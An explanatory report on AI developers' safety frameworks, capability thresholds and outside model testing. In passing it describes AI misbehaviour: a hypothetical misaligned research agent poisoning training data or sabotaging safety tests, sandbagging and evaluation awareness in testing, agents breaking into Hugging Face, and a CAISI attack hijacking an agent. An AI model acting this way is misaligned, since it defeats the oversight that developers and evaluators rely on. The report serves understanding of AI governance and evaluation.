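# AI developers' safety frameworks, their outside reviewers, and behavioural assurance

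## Background: safety frameworks, evaluations and outside reviewers

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what any model can do at the time. Familiar examples are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Nobody has defined the boundary exactly. The joint safety commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 define frontier AI by ability, as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones (AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines it by ability and sets no minimum for model size or training compute. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, a state bill on AI transparency, instead identifies these developers by their use of an extraordinarily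 high amount of computing power.

Most of the best-known developers now publish a safety framework, a policy that links tests for severe risks to safeguards and to decisions about training, using and releasing a model. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks rest on a conditional promise. As the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) puts it, if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the company will if necessary delay release or development until they are. For example, if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company must ensure that consumers cannot easily get that help from it. The "if" condition is a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability that calls for stated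 safeguards once a model reaches it.

### The risks the frameworks address

Frameworks deal mainly with severe harm and leave most everyday faults of AI systems to other policies. In its first framework, Anthropic (2023) set the threshold at large-scale devastation that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

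The worry about biological and chemical weapons is that a capable model might help people without the necessary training build one by guiding them through the laboratory work. Someone with enough training in biology could probably build a dangerous weapon already, as METR argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). (METR, then called ARC Evals, is a research nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own.) Attackers could also use a model to automate or strengthen cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.

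Automated AI research is a less obvious danger because companies also want it. It becomes dangerous mainly in combination with loss of control, which Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) define in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* as a scenario in which humans temporarily or permanently no longer control an AI system and its effects. They argue that no developer has a reliable method for alignment, which means making a model act as its developers intend. A company that hands its research to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, may therefore unknowingly hand some of it to a misaligned agent. That agent could poison the next model's training data or sabotage the tests that would have exposed that model's faults. Each generation would then inherit the misalignment and be more capable than the last.

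This cycle is a hypothesis, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that people still set the higher-level direction of research and make the important decisions. But smaller failures of control have already occurred. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as ITPro reports in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Developers cover these risks unevenly, and focus much more on what people might do with a model than on what a model might do unprompted. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, and ten cover cyberattacks, or eleven counting Cohere's entry on malware. Only six cover automated AI research. Only Naver and xAI list loss of control under that name, though Google DeepMind has a heading for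 misalignment and Magic has one for models that replicate themselves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a minority of frameworks also cover other kinds of harm, such as child sexual exploitation and unlawful discrimination at scale.

### How the frameworks began

The companies' case for writing frameworks rests on the difficulty of predicting when dangerous abilities will appear. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Anthropic's chief executive said that the computation available for training was growing about eightfold a year, which made general improvement predictable (Amodei, 2023). But nobody could say when a model would acquire a particular skill, such as building biological weapons. He compared this to a car industry in which any new model might spontaneously sprout a rocket booster. A developer therefore needs to test often as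 its models grow and to decide beforehand what it will do about a bad result.

METR, which developed the idea, saw two further attractions in it. People who thought AI extremely dangerous and people who thought it too early to worry could both accept a rule that halts development only when tests find a dangerous ability. The policies would also give governments a field-tested basis for regulation. METR also acknowledged weaknesses. It expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and it could not promise that evaluations would catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. It also foresaw that cautious companies might slow down while reckless ones raced ahead. To address this, it proposed an escape clause that would let a developer continue scaling if it judged the risk from its rivals unacceptably high, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its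 own scaling was no longer safe.

Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with the original idea. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous organisms. Level 1 included systems such as a chess program. Anthropic said the chatbots of the day appeared to be at level 2, because they showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but nothing reliable enough to add to what a search engine offers. Level 3 was for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that show low-level autonomy. The company would have to pause training if it outran their ability to put the required protections in place. Anthropic left level 4 undefined and warned that its safety measures might depend on methods of assurance that were still unsolved research problems, such as inspecting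 a model's internal workings to show that it is unlikely to do certain catastrophic things. Anthropic has since revised the policy repeatedly, and version 3.4 heads the list in METR's *Published company policies*.

Governments then took up the model. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, the UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Ten were North American: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty.

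The signatories agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Each was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They promised much less on outside scrutiny, agreeing to take account of external evaluations "as appropriate" and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess their models and their compliance.

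By METR's count, twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025; last revised March 2026) gives the same number. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) puts it at "at least 12", more than double the figure of a year earlier. Of the other eight signatories, six have published nothing of the kind, according to METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM has only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung has a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. Some of these companies may have published a framework since.

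### Tests, documents and internal use

An evaluation is a structured test of a model. Some evaluations measure capability, or what a model can do. Anthropic, for example, tested how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices with tasks relevant to biological weapons. Others measure propensity, or what a model tends to do. Testers might set a coding task that has no honest solution and watch whether the model cheats. Testers can infer little about one from the other, because a model that is able to write malicious software may never do so unasked. Propensity tests can also be unrepresentative if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

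A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk. Examples include monitoring, access limits, training a model to decline requests for help with hacking, and protecting a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) from theft.

Developers report on all this in several kinds of document. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. It might include the model's score on a set of hacking exercises and how often it refused dangerous requests. NPR found that system cards can give little detail on how the company reached its results. A developer uses a risk report to argue how much danger its models and practices pose. For example, it might argue that the agents writing its code could not do serious damage unnoticed, and offer monitoring records as evidence.

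A safety case is a stricter format, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The developer of a public chatbot could argue that the model refuses questions about weapons, that filters block the answers when it fails to refuse, and that expert testers failed to defeat the two together. Amodei suggested something similar in 2023 when he said that models at level 4 would probably need an "affirmative case" for their safety.

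Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that developed it, often before or without public release. Anthropic reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026. Pistillo and colleagues pair this figure with Anthropic's disclosure that automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, of which people read about 50. A framework that covered only public release would miss this activity.

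### Who the outside reviewers are

An outside reviewer is a person or organisation not employed by the developer that tests the developer's models or examines its safety claims. NPR cites an estimate that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

Two government institutes matter most, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The UK institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and probes their safeguards, sometimes before release, but it depends on the companies for access. Four major developers agreed in November 2023 to let it test models early, but three had not done so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). CAISI tests models for national-security risks and works on standards. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues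 addressed their proposals to a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This may be CAISI under a new name, but that is only an inference from the similar names.

Among the research organisations, METR specialises in autonomy, meaning how far a model can get on long tasks without help. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, looks for models that covertly act against their developers' intentions and examines whether existing safeguards would detect this. SecureBio tests what models know and can do in biology. Transluce studies how models behave and how well tests measure that behaviour. Its task at OpenAI is to find what the company's own alignment evaluations miss.

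Commercial firms do some of the same work. Irregular, a security company, tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Goodfire analyses models while they are still in training. In September 2026, the consulting group Accenture, which owns the British AI company Faculty, agreed to provide Anthropic with embedded evaluators. Embedded evaluators work within the company they review and have access to its internal systems, documents or staff.

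### What remains to be settled

The protection these arrangements give depends on what companies have promised, who checks, and whether a company must show that its model behaves well before relying on it. The promises are in writing, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* judges that they have "weak teeth" because some frameworks lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Outside review still depends largely on agreement between the reviewer and the company. Six companies pledged at the White House in September 2026 to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but NPR found no law that requires outside evaluation.

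Demonstrating good behaviour is the least developed of these. Early frameworks mostly did not need it, because a model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect however it tends to behave. Once a model is capable enough to cause one, the developer can try to contain it or seek behavioural assurance, which is justified confidence that the model will act within stated limits, based on how it has acted in tests and in use. A company may run many behavioural tests without having committed to meeting that standard.

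## What the frameworks contain

Most frameworks set out their if-then commitments in the same order: risk domains, capability thresholds, evaluations, safeguards, a decision on whether the safeguards are good enough, and some published account of that decision. Companies define these steps very differently, and they can use similar wording to commit to quite different things.

The texts also change quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, its fifth version that year. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach to the gravest risks. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise this framework, so version 2, which METR used for its December 2025 comparison, may no longer be the latest. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements. It serves as the company's framework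 under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and as the public summary that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for.

METR's comparison also covers the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon as of December 2025. Google DeepMind's framework was then at version 3.0. The company reportedly revised it in April 2026, so some details below may have changed.

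### Risk domains

Companies set different thresholds for severe harm. OpenAI's Governance Framework covers any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for much larger harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and addresses California's legal definition in separate documents. A cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage would meet OpenAI's threshold, but probably not Anthropic's.

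Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. None concerns cyberattacks, so although Anthropic can still test a model's hacking skills, those skills alone cannot make it meet a threshold. According to METR, version 2.2 treated cyber operations as a risk domain. That version's weapons thresholds also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

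OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The Governance Framework covers a broader range of risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI has developed some of these areas more than others. Among the weapons risks it concentrates on biology, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting and partly because building one still requires fissile material. It has no tiers for manipulation, such as election interference, and thinks that monitoring a model in use may work better there than testing it beforehand. It describes its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

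Meta's framework covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, the narrowest list among the large developers. Google DeepMind's list is the longest and covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment.

### Capability thresholds

How demanding a weapons threshold is depends largely on whom the model helps and what help that person could have found anyway.

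Anthropic calls its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2, although the policy itself uses only the longer descriptions. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon, whether new or existing, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

CB-2 concerns new weapons, which almost nobody could develop without scarce experts. Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. With only the best AI models of 2023 to help, this team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model reaches CB-2 if the team could use it in place of that specialist for the whole job, from designing the agent to testing, formulating and spreading it, and if the resulting weapon could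 cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic adopted this wording in version 3.3, of May 2026. In version 2.2, the higher weapons threshold concerned substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

OpenAI sets similar thresholds under different names. According to version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, as quoted by METR, a model has High biological and chemical capability if it gives meaningful help to a novice, someone with basic relevant training, in creating a known threat. It has Critical capability if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention once connected to the right equipment. In general, High means that a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical means that it creates a new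 route with no ready precedent.

Microsoft uses four levels, from low to critical, and grades them partly by the education of the person the model helps. Giving a PhD-level expert some help with a known weapon is medium. Giving someone with a general science education meaningful help with a known weapon is high, and significantly lowering the barriers for a low-skilled person is critical. Microsoft's "high" therefore overlaps with OpenAI's "High", but Microsoft's also covers giving an expert meaningful help with a novel weapon, while OpenAI would reserve Critical for helping an expert create a highly dangerous novel threat. Comparing the two companies' system cards by level names alone could easily mislead a reader.

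The companies also measure this help against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world that has no generative AI. Fixed baselines stop a threshold from drifting upwards as AI improves. Meta instead asks whether a model would "uniquely" enable a threat scenario. If a rival's model already offered the same help, Meta could arguably conclude that its own had not reached the threshold, even though the danger to the public was the same.

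A threshold for automated research is harder to define than one for weapons. Anthropic rewrote its threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the concept has been hard to make measurable. The company will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if it observes or expects AI to progress at twice the normal rate and automation is plausibly a major reason.

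Doubling the rate of progress here means making two normal years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, developers use three times as much computation and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective computation behind a model grows ninefold. Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold increase in one year (9 × 9), rather than an 18-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because progress may not rise in proportion to research effort.

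The pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI, and the trend must look likely to lead to further acceleration.

Under the July revision, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if growth in computing power slowed and AI systems doing research made up the difference, keeping overall progress level. AI would be doing much of the work in that case, but Anthropic wants to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement. This is a reasonable way to detect a runaway process but a poor way to detect dependence on AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues describe the danger of handing research to agents that may be misaligned, which would exist in such a company whether or not progress was speeding up.

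### Evaluations

Testers cannot observe directly whether a model could help someone release a pathogen, so they rely on indirect evidence. OpenAI starts with tests that it can run at scale, and decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have reached a new capability tier. A low score can help rule the tier out, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it. A model that fails basic hacking exercises is unlikely to be able to attack a hardened system, for example, but one that completes them all might still fail against a real target. OpenAI then gathers slower and more expensive evidence, including third-party tests and attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, and makes an overall judgement.

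OpenAI also treats a model's results in a single round of testing as a lower bound on its abilities, because someone may later find better prompts or connect the model to better tools. Evaluators call bringing out a model's full ability "elicitation", and METR found commitments to it in seven of the twelve frameworks it compared. Those seven included the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, but not xAI's. xAI's framework also did not specify how often the company would test its models, while nine of the others did.

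xAI relies more on numbers. METR singles out its framework and that of Magic, a smaller developer, for their heavy emphasis on quantitative benchmarks. The advantage is that an outsider can see whether a model has passed a stated score. The disadvantage is that the benchmark may be a poor stand-in for the danger, and a developer can satisfy the number without having learned much about the risk.

In version 2.0 of its framework, released in 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests could miss emerging risks or be more cautious than the threshold warranted. Anthropic now acknowledges that it cannot say in much detail beforehand which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. This lets the company use the best test available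 at the time, but outsiders cannot check in advance what result would count against a model. Anthropic also concedes that companies may differ greatly on what good risk assessment is.

### Safeguards

OpenAI's two named levels differ mainly in when safeguards are required. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, a model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it, and appropriate security while the company develops it. A model with Critical capability also needs sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Safeguards during development matter because someone could steal an unreleased model's weights, or the company's own staff or agents could misuse it.

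The Governance Framework lists some of OpenAI's security measures, including encrypting the weights of unreleased models, requiring several people to approve access to them, and running models in isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has reduced the risk. The framework does not quantify the acceptable level.

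Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit to following the recommendations if other developers do not. For CB-1, it plans to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections. (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a term that Anthropic now uses for sets of safeguards.) These protections include security controls, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's restrictions), and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. Trusted users, such as vetted researchers, can be exempted from the classifiers. For CB-2, Anthropic would extend protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon, and share its findings with policymakers.

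The plan and the recommendations differ most at these upper thresholds. Anthropic recommends that any developer with a CB-2 model be able to argue convincingly that even well-funded attackers could not reliably jailbreak the model or steal its weights. It thinks this would probably require security at about SL4, a demanding level on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic's own plan for CB-2 has no such requirement.

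Once automated research reaches its threshold, Anthropic plans to run ambitious research projects on security, test its models' behaviour systematically, and keep central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for threats from staff or from other models. Anthropic also wanted its own jailbreak testing to outperform everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records this goal as complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The company had built an automated system and compared it with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic's own test for the goal was a report comparing its findings with those of the bounty hunters.

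Companies sometimes add safeguards outside their frameworks. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. The wait addresses the same danger as the automated research threshold, but version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework contains no waiting period. Amodei, the company's chief executive, recommended a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

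The other frameworks are generally less specific, at least in their central promises. Amazon's development team will apply "appropriate safeguards" once evaluations show a model has crossed a threshold. Meta will stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight. Amazon and xAI had conditions only for deployment, and those do not cover the period when a dangerous model exists but the public cannot yet use it.

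### Who decides and what the company publishes

At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report and collect criticism of it from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only when a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

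OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, advises on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. It also approves the company's accounts of how a model could cause severe harm, from which the company derives its thresholds. For European purposes, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee the risks. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board reviews material changes to the Governance Framework, but not each release. In both companies, the people who judge the safeguards work for the developer or sit on its governing bodies.

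Both companies publish their conclusions, but on different schedules. OpenAI prepares a safety report for each model the framework covers and publishes details in system cards or similar documents at launch. Every six months, it considers whether the reports for its most capable models need updating. It can decide against an update if, for instance, it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

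Anthropic publishes a risk report covering all its public models every three to six months. The report also covers any internal model that does fully autonomous research on a large scale, or that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in an earlier report. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds. OpenAI's Governance Framework covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight.

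Anthropic may remove material from the public version of a risk report for legal reasons, or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists, and it tries to explain each one briefly. At least 200 employees receive the full text. Until July 2026, the policy promised it to all staff with regular clearance.

### The wording on outside review

How firmly a developer commits to involving outsiders often depends on a single verb. In the Governance Framework, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which allows it to consult them but does not require it to. Those experts might test a model, probe its safeguards or advise the Safety Advisory Group before a release.

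Anthropic uses stronger verbs, but attaches conditions to most of them. Its general promise is that it "will work toward a practice" of comprehensive public review, and it calls the arrangement an experiment. It firmly commits to a full outside review only when a risk report meets both of these conditions:

- The report covers a "highly capable" model, which means one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated research threshold.
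- The public version is "significantly redacted", so that an outside reader could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with the company's conclusions.

Anthropic has an automatic duty to commission a review only if a model is highly capable and the report is significantly redacted. The company's officers determine whether the model is highly capable, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each find that the report is significantly redacted. Since version 3.2, of April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review of all or part of any report, even if those conditions are not met. Anthropic must then carry it out, though it can keep the result private. About once a year, the company will also commission a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its judgements about risk were right.

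In November 2026, Anthropic's announcements exposed an ambiguity in the first condition. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company disclosed that it had met the automated research threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that this model did not meet the threshold, although the assessment was uncertain.

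These statements can both be true, as Zinner points out, because the threshold covers expected acceleration as well as the abilities of a particular model. But the duty to commission a review applies when a model crosses the threshold. On a literal reading, Anthropic could have met the threshold without having a single highly capable model, and so without having to commission a review. Another passage suggests otherwise. It lists the steps that Anthropic plans to take at this threshold, which include publishing risk reports "subject to external review" by at least one disinterested party, with no mention of redactions. The company told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. By then METR had already reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, so the company may be getting external reviews before it is required to.

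For the remaining companies, METR reports only a general pattern. All twelve frameworks contain something on accountability, which METR defines as an intention to set up internal and external oversight. The table compares seven companies, and its last five rows follow METR's December 2025 account.

| Company | Risk domains | Threshold names | Main safeguards | Decisions and outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
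| Anthropic (version 3.4) | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned models in high-stakes settings; automated research | Descriptive thresholds, including CB-1 and CB-2 | ASL-3 protections for CB-1, wider coverage for CB-2, and logging, security research and behavioural tests for automated research | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Outside review: "will" for significantly redacted reports on highly capable models or at the Trust's request; otherwise "will work toward" |
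| OpenAI (Preparedness Framework 2 and Governance Framework) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; self-improvement. The Governance Framework adds nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and loss of control | High and Critical; Tiers 1 to 3 | Before deployment at High; during development as well at Critical | Safety Advisory Group recommends. Outside input: "may" |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment | Critical Capability Levels | Protection of weights, limits on deployment, conditions for halting deployment and development | General intention of internal and external oversight |
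| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Moderate, high and critical risk | As for Google DeepMind; stops development if it cannot mitigate a critical risk | General intention |
| xAI | Malicious use; loss of control | Quantitative thresholds | Protection of weights, limits on deployment, conditions for halting deployment | General intention |
| Microsoft | Weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | Low, medium, high and critical risk | As for Google DeepMind | General intention |
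| Amazon | Weapons; cyberattacks; automated research | Critical Capability Thresholds | As for xAI | General intention |

The Chinese developer DeepSeek, like Mistral AI, was not among the twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. Unlike Mistral, it has not signed the Seoul commitments.

### Two threshold decisions

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026 shows how the steps fit together. The risk domain was cyberattacks and the threshold was Critical, the higher of OpenAI's two levels. For biological and chemical threats, Tiers 2 and 3 of the Governance Framework repeat the definitions of High and Critical almost word for word, so Tier 3 is probably a good guide to Critical for cyberattacks too. A model reaches Tier 3 for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human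 help. It also reaches Tier 3 if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had Critical cyber capability. It had not established that the model had this capability. But tests of this kind are better at showing that a model is below a threshold than that it has reached one, and OpenAI states in the Governance Framework that when in doubt it has treated models as having crossed the threshold. If it treats Astra as Critical, version 2 of the Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards around the model during development, even if OpenAI never releases it.

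OpenAI designated the model Critical, the top level of its scale, on 1 September and began a restricted release two days later. The Critical level allows release if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and restricting access is one such safeguard. It was up to OpenAI to decide whether the restrictions were sufficient. It could ask outside experts for their opinion, but the Governance Framework did not require it to.

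After the decision, OpenAI may also need to add a higher tier for cyberattacks or redraw its existing ones. The EU's code of practice, in the passage that METR quotes, asks developers to define, for each risk, at least one tier that their model has not reached. If Critical does correspond to Tier 3, Astra reached the highest tier that the Governance Framework had for cyberattacks.

Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It accepted that the model could significantly help a science graduate produce a known kind of weapon if nothing stood in the way. It did not think that a well-funded team could develop a new kind by using the model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists.

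Anthropic's plan for CB-1 is to keep or improve the ASL-3 protections it already had, so reaching that threshold did not require it to invent new ones. CB-2 would have required Anthropic to extend those protections to more uses and to share with policymakers its findings on the most likely routes to a new weapon. Which threshold the model reached therefore determined how much of its work in biology and chemistry Anthropic had to screen. If Opus 5.5 had instead shown Astra's ability in cyberattacks, no threshold in Anthropic's policy would have applied directly to that ability.

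## Testing of models by outside evaluators

Outside testing is older than the safety frameworks. A developer gives a reviewer access to a model, usually before release, and the reviewer runs its own tests. The developer can then compare the results with its own before deciding which thresholds the model has reached and what safeguards it needs. Because the frameworks mostly leave outside input to the developer's discretion, the two sides agree privately on the terms of testing, which affect how much the reviewer can learn.

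### Forms of assessment and their terms

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of outside assessment. One is independent evaluation, in which an outside team applies its own methods to one area of risk and reaches its own conclusion. Outside teams assessed how well GPT-5 could work alone on long tasks, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks.

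In a methodology review, outside evaluators check the developer's work without repeating it. OpenAI used one for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. To estimate the worst case, OpenAI retrained the model itself to see whether a malicious user could bring it to High capability in biology or hacking. Few outside organisations have the equipment to do the same, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine its methods and results over several weeks. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. Such reviewers can find flaws in the developer's reasoning, but they have no measurements of their own to compare with the developer's.

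In the third form, specialists try the model and judge its answers. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel of experts invented their own biological scenarios and tried them on a version trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. They then scored separately how much its answers would help an expert like themselves and a novice. These scores are informed opinions, and an expert may misjudge what a novice could do with the same advice.

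Independent testers can examine only what the developer gives them. By default, OpenAI provides models that are ready for release. When it considers deeper access necessary, it may provide versions with fewer safeguards or let testers read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Reading this reasoning can expose sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms because it detects a test.

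Testers also need time. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to a five-day evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and reduced its scope to fit, but received only four business days. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

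OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications. It says this review is meant to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published give it more power than this explanation suggests. One requires OpenAI's written approval before an assessor publishes or discloses its research, and sets no limit on the grounds for refusal. Confidential information includes the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement. Another excerpt is less restrictive. It exempts non-commercial research on publicly released versions and lifts most restrictions after two years, except those on trade secrets.

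When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that preceded Astra, it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the draft for confidential material but would not approve its safety conclusions (METR, 2026). METR did not change any conclusions as a result of this check. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

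### From informal pilots to government tests

The first outside tests were informal. In 2023, ARC Evals, now METR, examined early versions of GPT-4 but could not retrain them and had no access to the version that OpenAI released. METR later stressed that it had not audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found and no formal expectation that the results would affect release. Government testing followed, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had begun testing models before release by February 2024. That November, AISI and the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, published their first joint test, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model completed 90% of the non-expert hacking tasks but 36% of the tasks at the next level, apprentice, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*.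 Testers also used jailbreaks to obtain answers that the safeguards should have prevented.

Some outside tests find faults that a developer can repair. In July 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two security flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI first thought attackers could not exploit them. CAISI then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, producing an attack that worked about half the time and could have given an outsider control of the computer systems the agent was using. This finding was easier to act on than an estimate of a model's general abilities because it needed little interpretation, since the attack either worked or did not.

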